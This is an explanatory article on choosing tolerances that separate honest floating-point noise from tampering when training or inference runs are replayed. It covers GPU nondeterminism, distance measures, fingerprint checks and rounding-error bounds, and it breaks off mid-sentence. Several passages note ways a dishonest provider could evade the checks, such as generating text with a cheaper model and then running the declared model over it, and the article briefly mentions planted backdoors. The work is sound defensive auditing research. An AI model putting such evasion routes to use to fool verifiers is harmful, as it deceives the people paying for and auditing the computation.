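# Setting tolerances that separate honest numerical noise from tampering when neural network computations are re-run

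## Re-execution checks and why honest runs disagree

Re-execution, also called replay, checks a computation by running it again from the same inputs and comparing the results. In machine learning, it serves people who pay someone else to train or run a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (its weights) that training adjusts step by step. The provider, or trainer when the work is training, does the original computation. The verifier re-runs it and decides whether to accept the provider's claim.

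*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that pays a trainer to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its own material. The trainer could secretly add data, plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular prompt) or save money by training less than agreed, and the start-up would see only the finished weights. A provider can also cheat during inference, when the finished model is run for users. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider can quietly substitute a smaller model or run the agreed one at lower precision.

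Take one concrete check. A trainer saves the weights every k steps and hands over two of these checkpoints, $W_t$ and $W_{t+k}$, with the data for the steps between them. The verifier loads $W_t$, runs the same k steps, gets its own version $W'_{t+k}$ and computes the discrepancy, for instance

$$d = \lVert W_{t+k} - W'_{t+k} \rVert .$$

If the trainer skipped steps or used different data, d should be large. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must hold besides the weights: the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the dataset. Without these, an honest replay diverges for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Even with all of them, d is usually not exactly zero for an honest trainer.

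### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most real numbers in floating point: a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that says where the point goes. Because the number of digits is fixed, almost every result has to move to a nearby number that the format can represent. For a sum, the computed value is

$$\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

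where u, the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. It is 2^-53 (about 1.1 × 10^-16) in 64-bit arithmetic and 2^-24 (about 6 × 10^-8) in 32-bit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, it is 2^-8, or roughly 0.4%.

One rounding error of this size hardly matters, but the errors depend on the order of the operations, so floating-point addition is not associative. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. None of the numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has an exact binary form, so each is stored with a small error. The sum of 0.1 and 0.2 falls between two representable numbers and rounds up to 0.30000000000000004, and the excess survives the last addition. The sum of 0.2 and 0.3 is exactly 0.5 because their storage errors cancel. Every addition here rounded correctly, so two parties could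 get these different answers without either doing anything wrong.

The gap can be much wider when the numbers differ in size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from Thinking Machines, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20, which returns 0. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. The essay also takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero, adds them in shuffled orders, and finds 102 different totals.

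Rounding results to a coarser format does not reliably hide the differences between honest runs. Srivastava and colleagues add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic in two different orders, then round each sum to 16 bits. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so one order gives 23.390625 and the other gives 23.375. Rounding has turned a difference in the last digits of the 32-bit sums into a difference in the fourth significant digit.

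### Why GPUs add in different orders

A kernel is the program that carries out an operator (one tensor-level step of a network, such as a matrix product or a softmax) on a GPU, and it runs on thousands of threads at once. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of K terms, where K is often in the thousands, and some orders of addition suit a GPU better than others.

Thread scheduling mostly does not explain why honest inference runs disagree, though it is usually blamed. It can matter when many threads add to one total through "atomic" additions, because the additions happen in whatever order the threads finish, and that order can change from run to run. The forward pass of a language model (the computation from input to output) normally contains no atomic additions, and Thinking Machines got identical bits every time when it repeated one bfloat16 matrix product a thousand times on a GPU.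 Training is less reproducible because it also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the standard neural-network library PyTorch, three of PyTorch's four implementations of attention have a nondeterministic backward pass by default. A setting makes two of them deterministic and switches the third off.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from summation orders that are fixed on each machine but differ between machines or situations. These orders depend partly on block sizes. A kernel cuts the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to a different group of threads. When there are too few tiles to keep the chip busy, it also cuts the K terms of each sum into segments, sums each segment separately and adds the partial sums, a technique known as split-K. Combining four partial sums of 1,024 terms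 gives different rounding from one running sum of 4,096.

Batch size also changes the order of operations. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows that included it by the same matrix. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The test is harsh because its positive and negative terms largely cancel, but batch size routinely varies on a busy server, depending on how many other people are sending requests. A verifier that replays one request alone may therefore get different numbers from an honest provider with the same GPU and software.

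Kernel choice is another source of disagreement. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, picks among many kernels by rules that depend on the GPU and the shape of the problem, and other software times several candidates and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran one such search on three NVIDIA GPU types, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 problem shapes. Repeating it on a single device changed the result for 1 of the 9, because timing noise changed the ranking of candidates with nearly equal speed. Tensor cores, the GPU's specialised matrix hardware, also round their intermediate sums in ways that vary by generation and that NVIDIA does not document.

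Models too large for one GPU are split across several, which is another reason honest runs disagree. Each GPU sums its own part of a matrix product and the GPUs then combine their partial sums, so a run on four GPUs groups the terms differently from a run on eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists this split, along with batch size and GPU architecture, among the reasons the same model gives different outputs.

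Fixing the random seed removes none of these differences, because a seed determines the random draws, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the order in which a kernel adds numbers. Srivastava and colleagues kept the seed, the software version and the library's deterministic settings the same across three GPU types, and the trained models still diverged. NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library* guarantees the same bits on every run only within one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of streaming multiprocessors (the blocks of cores that make up the chip). In the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user who got different results after an upgrade later noticed that the manual already ruled out this guarantee between toolkit versions.

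### The tolerance and its two errors

The discrepancies between runs that all followed the declared procedure form a distribution, the honest spread. The tolerance, τ, is the largest discrepancy that the verifier accepts. A false accusation happens when an honest run exceeds it, and a missed fraud when a tampered run stays within it:

$$\text{false accusation rate} = P(d > \tau \mid \text{honest}), \qquad \text{missed fraud rate} = P(d \le \tau \mid \text{tampered}).$$

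If the two distributions lie far apart, any τ in the gap will do. The difficult case is the one where they overlap, as in this sketch (h for honest runs, t for tampered ones, height for how common a discrepancy is):

```
  |           h h                     t t
  |        h       h               t       t
  |      h           h           t           t
  |    h               h   |   t               t
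  |  h                   h | t                   t
  |h                       |                       t
  |                     t  |  h                       t
  |                 t      |      h                       t
  +------------------------+--------------------------------->
                       tolerance                   discrepancy
```

Honest runs to the right of the line on the h curve are falsely accused, and tampered runs to the left of it on the t curve are missed. Moving the line reduces one kind of error and increases the other. As an invented example, suppose the base-10 logarithm of the discrepancy is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5 and a mean of −6 for honest runs and −4.5 for tampered ones.

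| Tolerance | False accusations | Missed fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 × 10^-6 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 5.6 × 10^-6 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 × 10^-5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The t curve, which describes tampered runs, is less certain than the curve for honest runs. The honest spread comes from rounding, and a verifier can sample it by running honest jobs. But a cheat chooses the size of his discrepancy, and if he knows the tolerance he will aim just below it. To reduce both false alarms and missed tampering, the verifier has to narrow the honest spread, for example by replaying on the same type of GPU the provider used.

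### When no tolerance is needed

If honest re-runs match exactly, the verifier can reject a run over a single differing bit. Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit, a system for auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), to require exact matches because any tolerance would give a cheat room to accumulate small shifts. It uses deterministic kernels, restores the complete training state from each checkpoint and replays on the same type of GPU with the same software. All 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit (900 on a 7-billion-parameter model, 900 on an 8-billion one and 300 on a 14-billion one). At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 13.4% longer with sequences of 512 tokens, 25.9% longer with 1,024 and 49.9% longer with 2,048, nearly all of it because of the deterministic kernels. The tests covered 300-step runs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights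 and trains small added matrices, so they are weak evidence about pretraining a large model across thousands of GPUs.

A verifier cannot always use deterministic replay. Its hardware may differ from the provider's, the provider may insist on the vendor's fastest kernels, or the two may not have agreed on a software stack before the work began. Yao and colleagues think deterministic replay is impractical in general because it gives up mature vendor libraries and forces engineers to redesign parallel sums by hand. ReplayAudit's figures weaken that objection for a fine-tuning job on one known type of GPU, but not for the case Yao and colleagues have in mind, a market in which any provider may use any accelerator.

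Some methods produce bit-identical results on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in higher precision than the model needs and log which way it rounded borderline values, so that the verifier could copy those choices. In 2024 this gave exact replication on three GPU types for models of up to 117 million parameters. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that add numbers in an order determined only by the shape of the problem. Their results matched bit for bit on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases, but the kernels cover only linear layers and leave attention and normalisation to the ordinary software. Both methods require the provider to adopt the special arithmetic before the run starts, so they can't be used for a model that has already been trained on vendor kernels.

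Where the bits will not match, the verifier has these decisions to make, in this order:

1. Choose what to compare (final weights, gradients, the outputs of single operators) and how to reduce the difference to one number.
2. Work out from rounding theory how large an honest discrepancy could get.
3. Measure the honest spread on real hardware.
4. Set the tolerance, with separate values for operators, training steps and number formats whose honest spreads differ.
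5. Fix the rule that turns a discrepancy beyond the tolerance into an accusation.
6. Estimate how much tampering the tolerance lets through, and return to step 4 if the answer is too much.

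## Choosing the quantity to compare and the distance measure

A verifier can compare weights, activations (the numbers passed between layers as the model runs), logits or tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the logits are the scores, one per token in the vocabulary, from which the model picks the next token. Each of these quantities barely changes under some kinds of tampering, and the distance measure, the formula that turns a difference into a single number, can hide other kinds.

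### What each quantity reveals

Weights are the natural quantity to compare when checking training, because they depend on the data, the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer. They take a lot of storage, though. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, not counting the optimizer's running averages. Small changes are also hard to detect, because swapping a few examples in one batch may move the weights less than rounding does over a long segment. Close agreement does not prove that the training data were genuine, either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that someone free to alter the dataset could fabricate checkpoints that pass a weight-distance check, so the verifier needs to pin down the data independently.

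Activations are a good quantity to compare when checking inference. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in one pass and records its own activations at every position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that this pass is often three to five times faster than generating the answer token by token. Activations respond continuously to changes in the model, its precision or the prompt, so every token supplies some evidence. However, they take up a lot of storage. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the last-layer activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 terabytes.

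A provider could write the text some other way and then run the declared model over it once to get matching activations, so a match does not show that the declared model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out this gap but think it gives little reason to cheat, since the provider still has to run the full model. By their speed figures, though, that pass takes well under half as much compute time as honest generation, so a provider with a cheap enough substitute could still save money.

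Logits provide similar evidence closer to the output, and inference software already computes them. A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 entries, so a full set of logits takes over 200 KB per token, and practical schemes send only the largest few. Comparing logits won't detect a changed temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of token is), because the sampler applies it afterwards. A backdoored model may give nearly normal logits and activations unless the prompt triggers the backdoor.

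The user already has the tokens, so the provider sends nothing extra, and tokens are the only one of the four quantities that reflects the sampling step. But they are a coarse signal. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, a token changes only if the disturbance to the gap between the top two logits is larger than the gap. Cooper and colleagues found that, for small x, a fraction between 0.06x and 0.17x of positions have a gap below x. A change that shifts the gap by 0.01 can therefore affect at most about 6 to 17 tokens in 10,000. Karvonen and colleagues, who sampled with a shared random seed, found that over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, and often over 95% still matched when the provider's setup was slightly wrong, so a verifier needs many tokens to tell the two cases apart.

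### Distances

Let a be the provider's vector of n numbers and b the verifier's. Four distances are in common use:

$$\ell_1 = \sum_i |a_i-b_i|, \qquad \ell_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}, \qquad \ell_\infty = \max_i |a_i-b_i|,$$

$$\text{cosine distance} = 1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2}.$$

The l1 distance adds up every difference, l2 gives large differences more weight, and l-infinity keeps only the largest. Cosine distance measures the angle between the vectors. Suppose rounding shifts each of a million weights by 10^-6, while in another run someone changes a single weight by 10^-3:

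| Difference | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 entries off by 10^-6 | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 |
| 1 entry off by 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 |

The l2 distance is the same for the single edit and the spread-out noise. The l-infinity distance is 1,000 times larger for the edit, while the l1 distance is 1,000 times larger for the noise. Honest rounding error tends to spread over many entries, so l-infinity is better for detecting a concentrated edit, although one honest entry with an unusually large rounding error can cause a false alarm.

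Cosine distance ignores rescaling, so dividing every logit by 1.1 gives a distance of zero even though it has the same effect on sampling as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Cosine distance also shrinks with the square of the angle, which makes small differences hard to measure. A perpendicular error of one part in 10,000 gives a distance of about 5 × 10^-9, which is lost to rounding when computed as 1 minus the cosine in 32-bit arithmetic, so the verifier should use 64-bit.

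A verifier can also keep a separate error for each entry, either absolute, |a_i − b_i|, or relative, |a_i − b_i| / |b_i|. Relative error makes large and small entries comparable, but it grows very large as b_i approaches zero and is undefined when b_i is exactly zero. For example, an error of 10^-8 in an entry that should be 10^-9 is a relative error of 1,000%, though it probably doesn't matter downstream.

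Near-zero entries are common in neural networks. Ong and colleagues compared bfloat16 activations from 2,000 honest queries to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, looking at the exponent, which sets a number's rough size. Out of 8.2 million entries, 16,071 had exponents that differed by 100 or more, a gap of at least 2^100 in size. These came from cancellation: two nearly equal numbers subtract to exactly zero in one run and to a tiny remainder in the other. All but 6 were in the smaller half of the entries. The usual remedy is to accept a difference if it is below an absolute floor plus a relative allowance:

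$$|a_i-b_i| \le \tau_{\text{abs}} + \tau_{\text{rel}}\,|b_i| .$$

Yao and colleagues keep the percentiles of the elementwise errors instead of one summary number, which preserves more of their shape.

Dividing a distance by a natural scale makes it easier to interpret. The simplest scale is the size of the reference vector, which gives ‖a − b‖ / ‖b‖. For weights, Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme for proving that someone trained a model, uses d_ref, the distance between two independently trained models. Zhang and colleagues describe d_ref as the distance between the final weights of two models that share an architecture, dataset and initialisation method but see the data in different orders. The tolerance must be larger than every honest discrepancy and smaller than d_ref.

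When Zhang and colleagues repeated the original experiments on small image classifiers, the largest honest discrepancy by l2 distance was 3.3% of d_ref for a ResNet-20 and 33% for a ResNet-50. By cosine distance, it was 0.4% for both. The low cosine figures do not prove that cosine separates honest runs from tampered ones better, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small, which makes small tampering look smaller too. The d_ref scale is also lenient, because a trainer who skips a few steps lands far closer to the honest result than an independently trained model does. This is one reason to divide by the size of the weight update instead.

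### Compressed comparisons

The provider cannot send full activations or logits for every token, so several schemes send a short fingerprint.

TOPLOC uses the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, because large values suffer least from rounding. The check has four steps:

1. At every 32nd generated token, the provider finds the 128 largest entries of the activation vector and records their positions and values.
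2. It encodes them as a polynomial, in whole-number arithmetic with a fixed modulus, whose value at each recorded position is the activation there. The 128 coefficients and the modulus take 258 bytes, against 262 KB for the full activations of 32 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model.
3. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model, finds its own 128 largest entries and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to recover the provider's values.
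4. It counts the entries whose exponents disagree. Where the exponents agree, it compares the mantissas (the stored significant digits).

For bfloat16, the verifier rejects the run if more than 38 exponents disagree, the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10, or the median difference exceeds 8. These cut-offs are the same for every model, and they are loose. A mantissa difference of 10 is 4% to 8% of a bfloat16 value, and the honest runs above averaged fewer than one exponent mismatch per vector.

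Ong and colleagues report no false accusations and no missed changes in tests with altered models, prompts and precision. The lack of false accusations is weak evidence, because they checked the cut-offs against the same honest errors they had used to set them. Karvonen and colleagues say the global threshold misses smaller deviations such as quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits).

Instead of activations, Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, compares log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its candidate tokens. The provider returns the top 20 for every generated token, rounded to the nearest 0.001 and compressed to about 25 to 31 bytes. The verifier picks 10 positions at random, recomputes the top 20 at each and keeps the candidates that appear on both lists. It pools the provider's values into one set and its own into another, then applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov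 test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions F and G:

$$D = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)| .$$

The test converts D into a p-value, and the verifier accepts if p is at least 0.95. Honest providers can pass this cut-off because the two samples contain the same candidates at the same positions, so honest values almost coincide and p comes out near 1. If the samples were independent draws from the same distribution, p would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cut-off would reject 95% of honest providers. Because they are not independent, the p-value works as a similarity score and does not measure the false accusation rate. Pooling also discards which value belonged to which token, so errors that cancel across the pool can go unnoticed.

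Inference.net, the company that developed the method, tested it on its own network with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 log probabilities per position. Honest providers on two GPU types scored above 0.999. An 8-bit version of the model scored about 0.150, and a 1-billion-parameter substitute scored about 0.006.

Singh also argues that TOPLOC checks only how the provider processes the prompt, and so would miss a provider who switches to a cheaper model to generate the answer. This seems to be a misreading, because in the tests by Ong and colleagues the provider saved activations throughout the generated text. Only the verifier used a single pass, to recompute those activations quickly. A provider could still evade both schemes by generating the text with a cheaper model and then running the right model over it.

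Random projection shortens the whole activation vector instead of picking its largest entries. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the activation vector and k is much smaller. The provider sends the k numbers Pa, and the verifier computes

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2 ,$$

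where â is its own activation vector. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says that random projections approximately preserve distances between vectors, up to a known scale. Here the rows of P are perpendicular and of unit length, so the projection shrinks a typical distance by a factor of about √(k/D). For k = 8 and D = 4,096 the factor is 0.044, and the tolerance has to allow for it. With so few numbers, one token gives only a rough estimate of the true distance, so the verifier averages over several. In one of their comparisons on matching GPUs, the projection needed half as many bytes per token as TOPLOC for the same detection accuracy.

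The token margin uses only the text, but provider and verifier must share the random seed for sampling. Many inference engines sample with the Gumbel-max trick: they add a random number to each logit and take the token with the highest total. With logits ℓ, temperature T and noise g from the shared seed, the verifier computes

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \hat t = \arg\max_i z_i .$$

If the provider returned token t*, the margin is

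$$\text{margin} = \min\left(z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}\right).$$

The measure is zero when the tokens match. Because the noise is identical on both sides, any disagreement comes from the logits or from a departure from the declared sampling procedure. The cap Δ_max limits the influence of rare outliers, including tokens that the verifier's sampling filters would have excluded.

In an invented example with T = 1, token A has logit 5.00 and noise 0.30, which total 5.30, and token B has logit 4.90 and noise 0.38, which total 5.28. The verifier picks A. If the provider returned B, the margin is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the provider returned a token with a total of 1.10, the margin is 4.20, and rounding is not a credible explanation.

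Providers may not expose their seeds or sampling code. One fallback is to test at temperature zero, where sampling isn't random and needs no seed, but a dishonest provider could cheat at every other setting. Another is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the verifier's model gives the returned tokens. It also needs no seed, but a provider with a degraded model can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. Karvonen and colleagues found that this reduced a cross-entropy detector to near chance, while the margin still worked.

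### Choosing the reference run

The methods above normally compare the provider's run with an honest run at the declared precision, while *IMMACULATE* uses an idealised high-precision run as the reference. If the rounding errors in two honest runs are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2 σ. The honest spread is only about σ when the reference has almost no rounding error. On matched hardware, however, the errors are not independent, and two honest runs can agree exactly. A matched re-run therefore gives the narrowest honest spread, but the spread against a high-precision reference does not depend on the verifier's choice of GPU.

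*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) defines the reference as the model evaluated with exact real numbers and approximates it in 32-bit arithmetic. The system is for providers who keep their weights secret. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic, then asks the provider to prove how it answered. The provider has already committed to its logits by sending a cryptographic hash, so it cannot change them later. In the prototype, the reference run takes place in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that can prove which program it ran. This run takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, so the auditor checks only a tiny share of requests.

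If the reference run chose its own tokens, it would soon pick a different one from the provider, and the two runs would then be continuing different texts and could no longer be usefully compared. Guo and colleagues make the reference take the provider's token at every step. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, the reference also follows the provider's routing. Disagreement still shows up as a distance between the two sets of logits at that step, and the runs stay aligned afterwards.

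The collection of these distances over all steps is the logit distance distribution. The main distance is total variation, which is half the l1 distance between the next-token probability distributions p (provider) and q (reference):

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

It runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.1 means that the two runs place a tenth of the probability on different tokens. Guo and colleagues counted how often the distance exceeded 0.1 when the provider ran the declared bfloat16 model, an 8-bit version of it, or a smaller model from the same family:

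| Model | Honest bfloat16 | 8-bit version | Smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

Large distances were between 28 and 240 times more common with the 8-bit version than in honest runs. Their rate in honest runs also varied about 25-fold across the four models, so a single cut-off on that rate would not suit every model.

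The auditor flags a request if the share of its steps whose distance exceeds t1 is above t2. To set t1 and t2, the auditor uses runs of the honest model and the 8-bit version on 600 prompts. The auditor picks the pair with the lowest estimated false accusation rate among those that flag at least 5% of the 8-bit requests. With that rate at 10^-5, the rule flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit requests, depending on the model and dataset, and 42% to 99% of requests answered by a smaller model.

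An auditor who checks many requests can catch a cheating provider even if the detection rate per request is low. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor catches 1% of those. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of detecting cheating, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 audits a day and reject the provider after four or more flags. This would catch the provider in this example on about 35% of days, and almost certainly within a month.

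The weak point is the false accusation rate. Guo and colleagues saw no false accusations in thousands of honest requests, and estimated the rate at 10^-5 by fitting a statistical model to the tail of the honest distribution. On their own, three thousand honest requests with no false accusations rule out only rates above about 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the four-flag rule would reject an honest provider on about 35% of days, as often as it catches the cheat.

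To avoid committing full logits, the provider can record only the set I of the K tokens it treated as highest-scoring. The verifier then measures the smallest total change to the reference logits ℓ that would make I the true top K:

$$\Delta(\ell, I) = \min_{\ell' :\ \mathrm{Top}_K(\ell') = I} \lVert \ell' - \ell \rVert_1 .$$

The distance is zero if the provider's set is correct. For K = 1, if the recorded token has a logit of 4.9 and only one other token scores higher, at 5.0, the distance is 0.1.

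### Matching the comparison to the suspected tampering

No single comparison covers everything, so the verifier should start from the tampering it suspects.

| Suspected tampering | Quantity to compare | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped training steps or substituted data | Weights at each checkpoint | l2, divided by the size of the update |
| Edit to a few weights | Weights | l-infinity |
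| Wrong learning rate | Change in weights over the segment | l2 (cosine misses a pure rescaling) |
| Smaller model used for inference | Logits | Total variation, or a comparison of top log probabilities |
| Lower precision | Activations | l2 after random projection, averaged over tokens |
| Hidden change to the prompt | Activations | Exponent and mantissa differences in the largest entries |
| Wrong temperature or sampling code | Tokens, with a shared seed | Token margin |
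| Text from a cheap model, activations from the right one | Tokens, with a shared seed | Token margin |
| Billing for tokens never generated | Logits at every billed step | Total variation against a high-precision run (argued by Guo and colleagues, not tested) |

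## Predicting honest discrepancy from rounding-error bounds

Before running anything, a verifier can calculate how large an honest discrepancy could get. Each floating-point operation has a maximum relative error, $u$, so the verifier can count the operations in an operator to bound how far an honest result can lie from the exact result, which real-number arithmetic would give. The standard example is the inner product $s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$, because every entry of a matrix product is an inner product and matrix products make up most of a neural network's arithmetic.

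### The worst case for an inner product

Suppose a kernel adds the products from left to right. Each product picks up one rounding error in the multiplication and another in every addition it passes through. The first product passes through all n − 1 additions and the last through only one, so no product picks up more than n errors. The kernel therefore returns

$$\hat s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i (1+\theta_i),$$

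where each 1 + θ_i is a product of at most n factors 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. This product is largest when every δ equals u, and (1 + u)^n is at most 1/(1 − nu) as long as nu is below 1. Subtracting 1 gives the classical bound:

$$|\theta_i| \le \gamma_n = \frac{nu}{1-nu}, \qquad |\hat s - s| \le \gamma_n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i y_i| .$$

For n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 2^-12 and γ_n is about 2.4 × 10^-4.

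The bound holds for every order of addition, because no order sends a product through more than n − 1 additions. If the kernel adds the 4,096 products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only 12 additions, and the factor falls to about 13u, or 7.7 × 10^-7. The verifier can use this smaller factor only if it knows that the provider's kernel adds that way. The number of roundings also depends on the hardware. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) analyzes the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes ab + c with a single rounding, and NVIDIA's tensor cores, which multiply 16-bit numbers exactly, round when they add, and round again if they store the result in a shorter format.

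The bound uses the sum of the products' absolute values, so cancellation increases the relative error it allows. For example, if 4,096 products of size about 1 have random signs, their absolute values add up to about 4,096, and the bound is about 1.0. The true sum is typically around 64, so the bound allows a relative error of about 1.6%.

When a verifier compares two computed results, a and b, each may err by up to the bound B in opposite directions:

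$$|a-b| \le |a-s| + |s-b| \le 2B .$$

For two 32-bit runs at n = 4,096, the tolerance has to be 4.9 × 10^-4 times the sum of absolute products. With a 64-bit reference, a tolerance of about B is enough. The difference matters for the theoretical check that Yao and colleagues propose in TAO, which computes an interval around each operator's computed output that must contain the exact output. Another honest GPU's 32-bit output can lie outside that interval, so a check that centres the interval on a 32-bit re-run needs to double its width.

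### The probabilistic bound

The worst case needs thousands of rounding errors to have the same sign. According to *Stochastic rounding variance and probabilistic bounds* (2022), the numerical analyst Wilkinson already suspected that the error from n operations grows like √n u. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned this rule of thumb into a theorem. They treat the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero, and the argument goes as follows:

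1. Take the logarithm of the product of n factors 1 + δ, which turns it into a sum of n random terms.
2. Each term log(1 + δ) is at most u/(1 − u) in size, and its mean is at most u²/(1 − u) in size.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded independent terms strays from its mean. The chance that the sum strays by more than λ√n u is at most 2 exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2).
4. Add the mean back and undo the logarithm.

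The result replaces γ_n with

$$\tilde\gamma_n(\lambda) = \exp\!\left(\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\right) - 1 \approx \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u .$$

The parameter λ sets the confidence. At λ = 4 and n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, the new factor is 4 × 64 × 2^-24, or about 1.5 × 10^-5, which is 16 times smaller than the worst-case factor.

The bound shrinks much further if the data also cancel. Higham and Mary's 2020 follow-up, *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, treats the data as random too. When the data have mean zero, the running total stays small, so each addition rounds by less, and the bound falls from √n u to a constant times u. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) estimates the constant at about √(2π), or 2.5, for normally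 distributed weights. The bound would then be 1.5 × 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the length of the sum.

### How much confidence λ = 4 buys

Yao and colleagues use λ = 4 and quote at least 99.93% confidence for a whole sum. The figure is 1 − 2 exp(−8), which is the confidence for one product of factors, i.e. for one θ_i. A sum has n terms, each with its own θ_i, and the bound needs all of them to stay within the limit. The 2019 inner-product theorem allows for this by adding up the chances of failure, so it guarantees a probability of only

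$$1 - 2n \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda^2(1-u)^2}{2}\right).$$

At n = 4,096 and λ = 4, the term subtracted from 1 is 2.7, so the lower bound on the probability is negative and guarantees nothing. The appendix to TAO uses the probability for one product in the bound for the sum, and nothing in its derivation justifies dropping the factor of n.

The 99.93% is still roughly correct, because a later proof reaches it another way. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, follow the total error of the sum as it builds up instead of bounding each θ_i separately. Every rounding adds δ times the value being rounded. If each δ has mean zero given all the earlier ones, the total error is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality says that if step k moves a martingale by at most c_k, then

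$$\Pr\!\left(|Z_{\text{final}}| \ge \lambda \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k c_k^2}\right) \le 2\exp(-\lambda^2/2).$$

In an inner product, every running total is at most 1 + γ_n times the sum of absolute products in magnitude. Each of the n − 1 additions therefore changes the error by at most about u Σ|x_i y_i|, and the n multiplications together add no more to the sum of squares than one addition does. The square root of that sum is at most √n u Σ|x_i y_i|, apart from a correction of about 0.02%. This again gives the bound with λ√n u, now with probability 1 − 2 exp(−λ²/2), which has no factor n.

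The martingale argument removes the factor from the failure probability for the error of one inner product, but the 2020 paper by Higham and Mary does not seem to. The form that Beuzeville and colleagues apply to networks still has a factor of n + 1 in the failure probability for each inner product.

Even without that factor, 99.93% is too low for the check that Yao and colleagues describe, in which the provider loses its deposit if any element of the output falls outside its bound. An operator with 2 million outputs has 2 million chances to fail, and at 0.07% each the guarantee allows about 1,400 failures. The remedy is a larger λ, which costs little because λ grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Bhola and Duraisamy (2024), in *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give it directly for a required confidence ζ:

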